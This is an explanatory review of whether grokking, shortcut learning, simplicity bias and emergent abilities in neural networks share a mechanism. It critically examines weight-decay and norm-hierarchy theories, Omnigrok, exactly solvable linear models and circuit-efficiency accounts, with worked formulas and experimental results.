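# Do grokking, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and emergent abilities in neural networks share a mechanism?

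## The four phenomena and what a common explanation would have to show

Neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples. Researchers have named four puzzling patterns in how they learn. In grokking, a network starts answering new examples correctly only long after it has fitted its training examples almost perfectly. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a superficial cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn or prefer simple functions. Emergent abilities are those that smaller models lack but larger models have, and they seem to appear suddenly.

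Researchers have mostly studied the four phenomena separately, but some now argue that two or more of them share a cause. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) traces grokking and emergent abilities to a competition inside the network between memorising and generalising. (Double descent is a test error that falls, rises and then falls again, for instance as models grow.) Truong and Truong (2026) make the widest claim in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They attribute all four phenomena to a slow shift from solutions with large weights to solutions with smaller ones, though for emergent abilities they call this a conjecture. Their claim is ambitious, because even grokking alone has several competing explanations, and according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has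 yet proposed a unified one.

### How a network learns

A network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights (also called parameters). Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. For tasks with a fixed set of answers the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With w for the weights, L for the training loss and η for the learning rate (the size of the step), one step is

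w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Most training uses a variant of gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient ∇L from a small random batch of examples, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight separately.

Researchers hold back some examples as test data to check how well the network does on examples it wasn't trained on. They usually report accuracy, the share of examples on which the network's most probable answer is the right one. Loss and accuracy can change quite differently. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5. The loss on that example falls from 2.3 to 0.9, but accuracy doesn't change. A small further shift in probability from the wrong answer to the right one would then make the network's answer correct.

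A large network can fit the same training data perfectly with many different settings of its weights. Some of these are memorising solutions, which fit the training examples one by one and fail on new ones, while others capture the rule behind the examples. The training loss does not distinguish between them, so some other factor must determine which solution training reaches. Much of the argument about a shared mechanism is about what that factor is.

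One candidate is the size of the weights. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … )

Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strength λ, the step becomes

w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

In a common set-up for grokking experiments, the learning rate η is 0.001 and the weight decay coefficient λ is 1, so each step removes 0.1% of every weight. A weight with zero gradient would halve in about 700 steps. Once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and weight decay is nearly the only thing still changing the weights. This is why weight decay is central to many theories of what happens after the training loss stops falling.

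### The founding examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Their best-known table is division modulo 97, where numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It trained on half of the table and reached close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level. For much of that time the test loss was getting worse.

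Power and colleagues found that the training and test curves moved closer together as the training set grew, and that the delay grew quickly as it shrank. On a table of permutations of five objects, near the smallest training set that still worked, 1% less data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On another table, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised, even when it saw 95% of the entries. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but Power and colleagues switched it off for the famous million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

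Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, define the delay more precisely, as the number of steps from the first with training accuracy of at least 99% to the first with test accuracy of at least 90%. Researchers disagree about how common such delays are outside toy problems. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) lists examples in image classification and in computing greatest common divisors, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) points to reports on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. But Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers get grokking on such data only by starting from greatly inflated weights, and that attempts to find it in realistic training have failed.

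The standard reference for shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the shapes are elsewhere, because it has learned location and not shape. Location is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people intend to use the network. Shape is a core feature, which predicts the label in both, but the training data doesn't favour either feature over the other.

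The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Such cases show why we need to distinguish an ordinary test, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data, from a shifted test, in which the source changes systematically. A network that relies on a shortcut passes the ordinary test, while one that has memorised its training data fails it. Any theory that treats memorisation in grokking as a kind of shortcut has to explain this difference.

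That networks pick up simple patterns early was known before either of these papers. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, reported that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, then put a number on it. They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for, that is, a rule that adds up the inputs with fixed weightings and compares the total with a threshold. Write F for the network's predictions, L for the linear classifier's predictions (here not the loss) and Y for the true labels. Their measure is

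μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where I(F; Y) is the information that the network's predictions carry about the labels, and I(F; Y | L) is the information they still add for someone who already has the linear classifier's predictions. If the last term is zero, the linear classifier explains everything the network has achieved so far.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a linear classifier explained almost all of a network's performance early in training. On one task built from CIFAR-10, it accounted for 80% of the network's performance at the end of this early phase, against 31% for a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. The network then learned more complicated functions, but it kept the linear part even when training continued until it fitted every example. The networks were trained with plain SGD and no weight decay, so this simple-to-complex ordering can arise without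 weight decay.

"Simple" meant "linear" in that experiment, but other groups use the word differently, and the three senses need not agree. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, and it fitted the slow waves first even when the fast ones were larger. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ranked features by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to predict the label, and trained networks relied on the digit alone. In some of their synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even though the complex ones predicted the label better.

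The experiments of Shah and colleagues also suggest the most direct link between any two of the four phenomena. If networks use the simplest feature available, and that feature is a background colour or a hospital's metal token, then simplicity bias produces shortcut learning. This link does not depend on a resemblance between learning curves, but it leaves open why networks have the bias and whether they ever stop using the simple feature.

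In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They collected published results and plotted performance against training computation. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jump came at 68 billion. Each point on these plots is a separate model, so the curves do not show how any one model changed during training.

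Wei and colleagues noted that on six of their tasks, cross-entropy loss improved with size among the small models while accuracy stayed flat, so some of the suddenness may come from the choice of metric. This later became the main criticism of emergent abilities. They also noted that the size at which an ability appears varies. PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Better training data is one possible reason.

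### How the four differ

| Phenomenon | What varies | Training loss at the change | Gap between training and test performance | Helps or harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training time | Already close to zero | Required: test accuracy must lag far behind at first | Helps |
| Shortcut learning | The data: the cue stops matching the label | Low, since the shortcut fits most or all training examples | None needed on ordinary test data; large on shifted test data | Harms |
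| Simplicity bias | Training time | Still falling | Not required | Either |
| Emergent abilities | Model size, usually along with computation | Lower in each larger model, with no jump | Not required | Mostly helps, though new risks can also appear |

Truong and Truong connect the first and last rows by saying that grokking appears as training time increases at a fixed model size, while emergence appears as model size increases at a fixed training time. But the two rows differ in the loss column, which is a problem for this comparison. A grokking network has no training loss left to reduce, so something other than the loss must move it to a better solution. Large language models still have plenty of loss left to reduce, so ordinary learning could be enough to explain why larger ones can do more.

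Simplicity bias also does not fit easily with grokking. If networks learn simple things first, we would expect them to learn the compact arithmetic rule before memorising the table, but in grokking they learn it afterwards. Either memorising is "simple" in some sense relevant to gradient descent, or something other than simplicity determines the order.

### Three tests for a shared mechanism

Geirhos and colleagues open their paper with Newton, whose law of gravitation explained tides, planetary orbits and falling objects together. The law unified them because the same quantities, mass and distance, determine the pull in every case, and we can calculate how much the pull changes when they change. It also explains why a pond has no noticeable tide. A common explanation of the four phenomena should meet the same standards. It should use the same measurable quantities for all four (the measurement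 test), predict how much each phenomenon changes when those quantities change (the intervention test), and account for cases where a phenomenon does not appear (the absence test).

The measurement test requires a single quantity that researchers can measure in all four cases and that means the same thing in each. Every network has a weight norm, but progress can come with shrinking weights in one case and growing weights in another. In the grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues, the norm rises while the network memorises and then falls until it generalises. Rahaman and colleagues tracked a related quantity, the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input, and found that it grows as the network moves on to higher-frequency waves. Emergent abilities involve comparing models of different sizes, and a larger model has more squared weights to add up. A theory based on weight norm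 would therefore have to specify how to correct for size.

Under the intervention test, changing the quantity must shift each phenomenon in the predicted direction. Good examples exist only for grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used an analysis of how training and test loss depend on the weight norm to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on arithmetic tasks. Producing and removing an effect gives much better evidence about its cause than observing it does, but these results are not evidence about the other three phenomena.

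Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm affected when networks generalised, but that no particular value was necessary. In their ordinary runs, networks of a given kind generalised at nearly the same norm each time, within 1–2% across a two-fold range of training-set sizes. These runs alone would suggest a threshold, but when the researchers held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still generalised, only later when the norm was higher.

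The absence test, which is the easiest to avoid, requires a theory to predict in advance when the phenomenon will not occur. The stars and moons provide a clear example. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not take the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. For grokking, a theory must predict when the network generalises without a delay and when it never generalises, as with x³ + xy² + y. A theory that makes weight decay essential must also explain the million-step run that had none. For emergent abilities, a theory must predict which tasks show a jump in performance and which improve smoothly with scale, such as answering trivia questions.

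### Why similar curves are weak evidence

Much of the intuition that these phenomena belong together comes from plots in which a line stays flat for a long time and then shoots up, whether the horizontal axis shows training steps or parameters. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues from grokking, scaling and similar jumps that neural networks obey universal principles of emergence, like those in physics, chemistry and biology. He stresses nonlinearity and extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, but practically every deep network has these features, including those that generalise straight away, so we can't use them to predict when a jump will be missing.

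A shape on a plot is not a quantity inside the network, so on its own it does not even pass the measurement test. It also does not show what to change in an experiment. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped function to test accuracy and training accuracy, so the shape appears even in the ordinary fitting of training data.

The same curve can also come from systems that lack the supposed cause. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found grokking in linear networks trained on linear tasks, which are simple enough that they could derive the whole course of training mathematically. They showed that the sharp rise in accuracy need not reflect a switch from memorising to understanding, and can be an artifact of how one measures accuracy. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the pattern in linear regression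 and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use a neural network. These results may mean that several causes produce the same curve. Miller and colleagues instead suggest that grokking may be possible wherever the search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. We can't tell from the curves alone which reading is right.

Finding a quantity that follows the curve is only slightly better. Jeffares and van der Schaar made the point with a parody. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' weights, and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance in both. This "unified theory" passes the measurement test, since anyone can count primes in any network. It would fail the next one, because nobody expects a network to generalise better if training encourages prime-valued weights.

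A mathematical model that reproduces a curve does not rule out other explanations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that one empirical phenomenon may allow several incompatible idealisations. The four phenomena could still share a cause despite their differences, just as gravity causes both tides and planetary orbits, which look nothing alike.

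## Weight decay as a slow move to smaller weights

The norm-hierarchy theory of Truong and Truong (March 2026) is the only one so far proposed to explain all four phenomena. They argue that superficial ways of fitting the training data need larger weights than sound ones, and that training finds a superficial one first. In their account, the time training takes to reach a sound solution depends on how far weight decay has to shrink the weights. The idea comes from earlier work on grokking, and the evidence for it is much stronger there than for the other three phenomena.

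### Omnigrok and the first delay formula

Liu and colleagues fixed the weight norm at different values, searched for the weights with the lowest training loss at each value, and recorded the training and test loss there. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high while the weights are too small to fit the data, then flat and close to zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a critical norm, w_c. Above that norm, many solutions fit the training data but fail on new examples.

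A network that starts with large weights quickly drops onto the flat part of the L, where weight decay is nearly the only thing still moving it. If each step removes a fraction γ of every weight (γ = ηλ for the update rule given earlier), the norm falls exponentially,

‖w(t)‖ ≈ ‖w(0)‖ e^(−γt)

and it reaches the critical norm after about

t ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖w(0)‖ / w_c)

steps. Liu and colleagues checked this by training one small network to imitate another. When the imitator started with weights twice the usual size, the time it took to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time it took to do well on new data was inversely proportional to it. When it started at half the usual size, it generalised quickly whatever the decay. The inverse relation also held for a transformer on modular addition, across roughly two orders of magnitude. On handwritten digits it held only for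 decay between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts, and in an experiment on molecules the delay appeared with no weight decay at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that training has some other, implicit tendency to simplify in these cases.

Omnigrok also gives a more complicated account for arithmetic, in which the weight norm stops falling freely once the weights are too small to fit the data with the network's current internal representation of the numbers. The training loss then rises, and its gradient begins to cancel the decay. Weight decay keeps pushing the network, but the loss determines where it goes, so the network drifts along the boundary between low and high loss. Its representation improves along the way, because a better representation can fit the data with smaller weights. If there is too little training data, this boundary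 never connects to the generalising solution and the network never gets there.

### The drift after fitting

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the drift with a model that has only two weights. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), the model gets close to (0, 2) within about ten steps. Its output is then roughly twice the second number, which is right for 1 + 1 but wrong when the two numbers differ. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the model along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), which happens to be correct addition.

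Musat proved that this picture also holds for larger networks with a squared-error loss, in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak decay. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the loss gradient is at right angles to the set, so it opposes movement off the set but doesn't affect movement along it. Weight decay alone therefore moves the weights along the set, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In small networks that learned modular addition, the actual steps matched this predicted direction best during the delayed improvement.

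Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for a broad class of losses. The network first behaves as if there were no weight decay and settles on a solution. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift towards smaller norms. In one of their experiments, a model had to reconstruct a 20 × 20 table, generated from three underlying patterns, given half of its entries. The model fitted the known entries almost immediately, using far more than three patterns. During the drift, all but three faded, and the error on the missing entries fell. In this case, the solution with the smaller norm was also simpler, in that it used fewer patterns.

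However, Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem is only about optimisation and does not imply that test performance improves. The drift may end at a solution with a smaller norm than its neighbours but not the smallest overall. The theorem also assumes that, without decay, the weights would settle at finite values. This excludes classification tasks where the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Modular arithmetic with cross-entropy, the classic grokking experiment, is one of these tasks.

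### From memorisation to shortcuts: the delay law

Truong and Truong extend this account from memorising solutions to shortcuts in general. They take the set of all weights with zero training loss and assume that it contains a shortcut region and a structured region, where the network uses the features that really determine the label. Write V for the squared weight norm. They assume that every shortcut solution has V of at least V_shortcut, that at least one structured solution has V of at most V_structured, and that V_shortcut is the larger of the two. They also assume that training reaches the shortcut region first. The remaining assumptions are technical: the gradient changes smoothly, it is zero wherever the training loss is zero, and the learning rate is small enough relative to the weight decay. The time the network takes to move from the shortcut to the structured solution is then

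T = Θ( (1/γ) log(V_shortcut / V_structured) )

The symbol Θ means that T equals the expression up to a constant factor. For plain gradient descent, γ is again ηλ. For AdamW, the variant of Adam used in most grokking experiments, Truong and Truong argue that γ is at least ηλ.

If the gradient is zero, each step multiplies every weight by (1 − γ), so the squared norm after t steps is (1 − γ)^(2t) times its starting value. Setting this squared norm equal to V_structured and solving for t gives the law. The logarithm appears because each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining norm.

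In the common set-up described earlier (η = 0.001 and λ = 1), weight decay alone halves the norm in about 693 steps. With λ = 0.1 it takes about 6,931. If the shortcut's norm is four times that of the structured solution, the network needs two halvings, which take about 1,386 steps with λ = 1 and 13,863 with λ = 0.1. The time is inversely proportional to λ but grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the norms, so a shortcut with 16 times the structured solution's norm takes only twice as long to leave as one with four times.

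Truong and Truong distinguish three regimes. With weak decay the network stays at the shortcut, with intermediate decay it leaves after a delay, and with strong decay it never fits the data. The first regime does not strictly follow from the law, which gives a finite delay for any positive λ. A network that seems to stay at the shortcut might leave it if trained for longer.

This ambiguity also affects the best evidence for the law, from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports 293 experiments, mostly with small transformers on modular arithmetic, where the memorising solution corresponds to the shortcut. The next table shows its results for modular addition at a learning rate of 0.001, alongside the time that weight decay alone would take to halve the norm.

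| Weight decay λ | Steps for pure decay to halve the norm | Networks that generalised | Mean step at which they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693,000 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 69,300 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 6,930 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,386 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 693 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 347 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 139 | 0 of 10 | – |

Truong and colleagues attribute the first two rows to weight decay that is too weak to create a gap between the norms. But they looked for generalisation over only 15,000 steps, which is about a fifth of the time that decay at λ = 0.01 takes to halve the weights, so the networks may not have had enough time to generalise.

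In the middle rows, networks generalise sooner as decay gets stronger. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the time by a factor of six, where a simple inverse relation would give ten. These times include the steps spent memorising, so the delay alone is a fairer test. Truong and colleagues multiplied the delay by λ and divided it by the logarithm of the measured norm ratio, which should give the same number at every λ if the law is right. The result was 625 at λ = 0.1 and 434 at λ = 1. They also used the law to forecast the delay as soon as a network finished memorising. The average error was 35%, so the forecasts are useful but far from exact.

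The law can also account for a case without grokking. In sparse parity, a network has to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a longer string is odd. In all 15 runs, the networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, or slightly earlier, and their norm was larger at the end of training than when they fitted the data. This fits the law, under which there should be no delay if the memorising solution has the smaller norm. However, this explanation is after the fact, because the final norm is known only once training is over.

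Truong and Truong face a similar problem with images, where the delay was not inversely proportional to λ. They add a condition, "clean norm separation", which requires some quantity that equals 1 for shortcut solutions and 0 for structured ones, moves in step with the norm, and switches quickly relative to the predicted delay. Researchers can check this only after observing the switch, so the condition can explain why the law failed on a dataset but is of little help in predicting where it will fail.

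### What the loss gradient does in the meantime

A more basic problem is that the derivation sets the loss gradient to zero at every step. The gradient is zero only on the zero-loss set, and shrinking all the weights generally takes the network off it. For example, a model with a single weight w and loss ½(w − 2)² has zero loss and zero gradient at w = 2, so weight decay starts to pull the weight down. Once w drops below 2, the gradient pulls it back up. With λ = 0.1, the two cancel at w ≈ 1.82 and the weight stays there, whereas pure decay would have taken it to zero.

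Truong and colleagues prove in the delay-law paper that no memorising solution with zero loss can be a resting point under weight decay. In this example, w = 2 isn't a resting point either, but that doesn't help, because the resting point is right next to it. The assumption of zero loss is even harder to defend with cross-entropy, because the loss would be exactly zero only if the network gave every right answer a probability of 1, which no finite weights can do.

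Truong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the gradient affects how fast the weights shrink. When γ is 0.001, pure decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step and therefore about 0.2% of the squared norm. In their runs the squared norm approached its final level at only 0.14% per step. They compare this with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction. The correct comparison is with 0.2%, so the contraction was slower than under pure decay, as we would expect if the gradient were resisting it. In the sparse parity runs the squared norm even grew by 64–97% after the networks had fitted the data, despite a weight decay of 1, so the gradient must have outweighed the decay.

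Truong and Truong do bring the gradient back when they analyse each layer of a network separately. They approximate it near the shortcut region as H(w − w_s), where w_s is the nearest shortcut solution and H describes how steeply the loss curves around it. A gradient of this form moves the weights back towards the shortcut. But Truong and Truong count it as extra help in leaving, and conclude that the output layer abandons the shortcut first. Their bound on a layer's squared norm is, leaving out noise,

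V(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηλ − 2ηακ) V(t) + 2ηακ V_s

Here κ measures the curvature, α is the share of the shortcut that the layer carries, and V_s is the layer's squared norm at the shortcut. They obtain a fast escape by looking only at the first term. If we keep the second term and repeat the step many times, the bound levels off at

V_s · 2ακ / (λ + 2ακ)

For λ = 0.1 and ακ = 1, this is 95% of V_s, and with stronger curvature the bound levels off even closer to V_s. So the bound gives no reason to think that the layer ever leaves the neighbourhood of the shortcut.

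A network can leave the shortcut for the structured solution only if the zero-loss set contains a path between them along which the norm keeps falling. Musat's two-weight model has such a path because its zero-loss set is a straight line. More generally, Boursier and colleagues proved that if the drift leads to an isolated local minimum of the norm, a network with weak enough decay stays close to that minimum however long it trains. This can happen even when there is a norm hierarchy, because the definition guarantees that a structured solution with a small norm exists but not that the network can reach it.

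A network whose norm has fallen far enough may still not have found the structured solution, because a huge number of weight settings share any given norm. In one of Truong and Truong's image experiments, two versions of the same network lost about two thirds of their squared norm from its peak, yet one scored 78% on images without the shortcut and the other 51%. Truong and Truong conclude that norm contraction is necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because networks generalised at a fixed norm in the experiments of Truong and colleagues described earlier and in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026).

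### A model that can be solved exactly

The total norm may be too crude a measure. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, examines which part of the weights matters in a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. The model trains on all its examples at once with a squared-error loss and momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one.

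Kim splits the possible changes to the weights into three groups. Some affect the model's predictions on the training data, and training settles these quickly. Others affect no predictions on any input. The rest, which Kim calls the grokking subspace, affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training data. In Musat's model, this subspace is the line along which w₁ rises as w₂ falls. Moving along it changes the model's answer to 3 + 1 but not to 1 + 1.

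The training loss has no effect on movement within the grokking subspace, so only weight decay acts there. The number of steps until this part of the weights comes within a small distance ε of its resting point is approximately

k ≈ ((1 − β) / (ηλ)) · log(starting distance / ε)

The factor 1 − β appears because momentum accumulates the effect of weight decay from step to step. This happens only if the decay enters as part of the gradient. If the training rule shrinks the weights directly, as AdamW does, the factor disappears and the wait at β = 0.95 is about 20 times as long. (Kim's proof covers plain momentum and not AdamW itself.)

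The logarithm here differs from the one in the norm-hierarchy law, as Musat's model shows. As the model moves from (0, 2) to (1, 1), its squared norm falls from 4 to 2. Pure decay would halve the squared norm in about 0.35/γ steps. After that many steps along the line, a model with very weak decay has only reached about (0.29, 1.71), and its output for 3 + 1 is 2.59. Bringing both weights within 1% of their correct values takes about 4.6/γ steps, about 13 times as many. The delay depends on how far the model starts from the right answer within the grokking subspace and how accurate it has to become. The ratio of the total norms is at best a rough stand-in for this.

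Kim tested the formulas on a model with 60 weights and eight training examples, in which 12 directions belong to the grokking subspace and 40 affect no prediction at all. After the model had fitted its data, Kim multiplied the component of its weights in the grokking subspace by various factors. The training predictions stayed the same, but the delay changed by about 480 steps times the logarithm of the factor, as the theory predicts. For example, doubling the component added about 330 steps. The experiment changes only the proposed cause, but in a model this simple it mainly confirms that the algebra is right.

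In a harder case, Kim trained a small real network on addition modulo 17. It fitted its training data after about 400 steps but needed about 10,500 to reach 90% test accuracy. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β. Among the runs that reached 90%, the time to do so was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). But the network's component in the grokking subspace, which Kim identified shortly after memorisation, shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. Kim attributes this to the network changing its features during training. The timing formula therefore worked even though the mechanism behind it did not hold in detail, so a delay proportional to 1/λ is not strong evidence for any particular mechanism.

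Kim is also unusually explicit about what the model leaves out. It does not explain:

- grokking without weight decay
- how a network learns new features
- the effect of training on random batches
- the sudden jump in test accuracy
- how the delay depends on the amount of training data
- the behaviour of adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

This list includes much of what made the original grokking experiments striking, such as the million-step run without weight decay and the steep growth of the delay as the training set shrinks. Even within the model, the slow phase does not always improve the test loss, which for some data falls below its final value and then slowly rises.

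### Which solution has the larger weights?

Truong and Truong also contradict themselves about the norms. They define shortcuts as the solutions with the larger norm, reasoning that a shortcut relies on a few features, such as the colour of a border, and needs large weights for them, while a structured solution uses many features with small weights. But when they argue that training reaches the shortcut first, they claim that the shortcut is closer to the small weights of a new network because it has the smaller norm. They cite the norm hierarchy as the reason, though in that hierarchy the shortcut has the larger norm.

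The theory depends on whether shortcuts or structured solutions have the smaller norm. If shortcuts do, the logarithm in the delay law is negative, and weight decay would tend to keep the network at the shortcut. If shortcuts have the larger norm, the delay law makes sense, but a network whose weights grow from a small start would reach the structured solution's norm first. Networks also don't always start with small weights. In a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on modular addition, the norm rose during memorisation, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised.

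Truong and Truong also argue that shortcuts come first because networks learn simple functions before complex ones, and because shortcuts lie in wide, flat regions of the loss that training finds easily. Neither argument depends on the norm, so the theory could still hold without the faulty argument. However, the first argument assumes simplicity bias, one of the four phenomena the theory is supposed to explain. Truong and Truong describe simple features as part of the first solution that fits the data, and complex features as learned only after the norm contracts. But the networks of Nakkiran and colleagues learned in this order without any weight decay, so simplicity bias looks more like an assumption of the theory than a consequence of it.

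### The extension to emergent abilities

For emergent abilities, Truong and Truong replace training time with model size. Suppose a language model can handle a task either by matching surface patterns or by reasoning step by step, and that both strategies fit the training data. Let N be the size of the model and B the number of training steps. The model gets as far as the structured strategy only if

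(1/γ) log(V_shortcut(N) / V_structured(N)) ≤ B

They conjecture that the ratio of the two norms shrinks as models grow. Small models would then finish training before the switch, while models above some critical size would complete it. The ability would therefore appear to arrive all at once, even though the ratio changes smoothly with size. For example, with γ = 0.0001, 10,000 training steps and a constant factor of 1, the switch requires a ratio below about 2.7. A model with a ratio of 3 would need about 11,000 steps, so it would not switch in time, but a larger model with a ratio of 2.5 would need only about 9,200.

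Truong and Truong derive four predictions, none of which they have tested:

1. The ratio of the shortcut norm to the structured norm falls steadily as models get larger.
2. Stronger weight decay lowers the size at which an ability appears, and very weak decay raises that size or prevents the ability from appearing.
3. During training, the weight norm peaks and starts to fall before accuracy on the task jumps.
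4. Abilities appear more sharply on tasks where the two strategies have clearly separate norms.

Truong and Truong suggest testing these predictions on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, which many research groups can afford. The second prediction looks the most informative because testing it involves changing the supposed cause and doesn't require identifying the shortcut and structured solutions inside a language model. The first and fourth do require this, and nobody has a method for measuring the norms of the two solutions separately. Truong and Truong list splitting the norm by feature as future work.

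The third prediction has a different weakness, which is that a language model has one total weight norm but acquires many abilities, at different sizes and points in training. A single peak in the norm can't serve as advance warning of each one. The reversed norm order is also a problem here, because Truong and Truong introduce the hypothesis by stating that the shortcut has the lower norm. On that assumption the left side of the inequality is negative, so models of every size would meet the condition and there would be no threshold to explain.

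## Competition between memorising and generalising circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) also explains grokking by weight decay, but instead of considering only the network's total weight norm, it compares how much norm different circuits need. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In the paper's account, a network can contain two kinds of circuit that fit the training data. A memorising circuit forms quickly, while a generalising circuit forms more slowly but needs less weight norm to produce the same output, so weight decay eventually favours it.

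### How one circuit replaces the other

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Larger weights produce larger logits, so the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights up even after the network gets every training example right. Weight decay pushes them down, and training settles where the two balance. This account fits cross-entropy better than the delay law does, because the delay law assumes that the loss gradient is zero.

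Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They analyse a simplified network whose output is a weighted sum of two fixed circuits. Write w_G and w_M for the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, and P_G and P_M for the norm that each needs at strength 1. If both circuits give the same logits on the training data, the training loss L depends only on their combined strength, and training minimises

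L(w_G + w_M) + (λ/2) [ (w_G^(1/n) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/n) P_M)² ]

where n reflects the network's depth. If n is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit ends up with all the strength. If n is below 2, both circuits survive, in the proportion

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2n/(2 − n))

For example, if n is 1.2 and memorising needs twice the norm, the generalising circuit ends up eight times as strong.

In a simulation with these values, the generalising circuit started out almost switched off, and the test loss fell long after the training loss. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation used fixed lookup tables as circuits, so it shows that slow learning and higher efficiency in the generalising circuit are enough to produce a grokking curve,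 but not that real networks contain such circuits.

### The critical amount of data

The argument for why memorising costs more is about what happens when the training set grows by one example. A generalising circuit already gets the new example right, so its cost stays the same. A memorising circuit almost certainly gets it wrong and needs extra weight to store it. If D is the number of training examples, P_G is constant while P_M(D) rises. With only a handful of examples memorising should be cheaper, so the two costs cross at a critical dataset size D_crit, where

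P_M(D_crit) = P_G

The network should grok above this size and go on memorising below it. The strength of weight decay does not appear in the equation, so it should affect how long the change takes but not which circuit dominates in the end.

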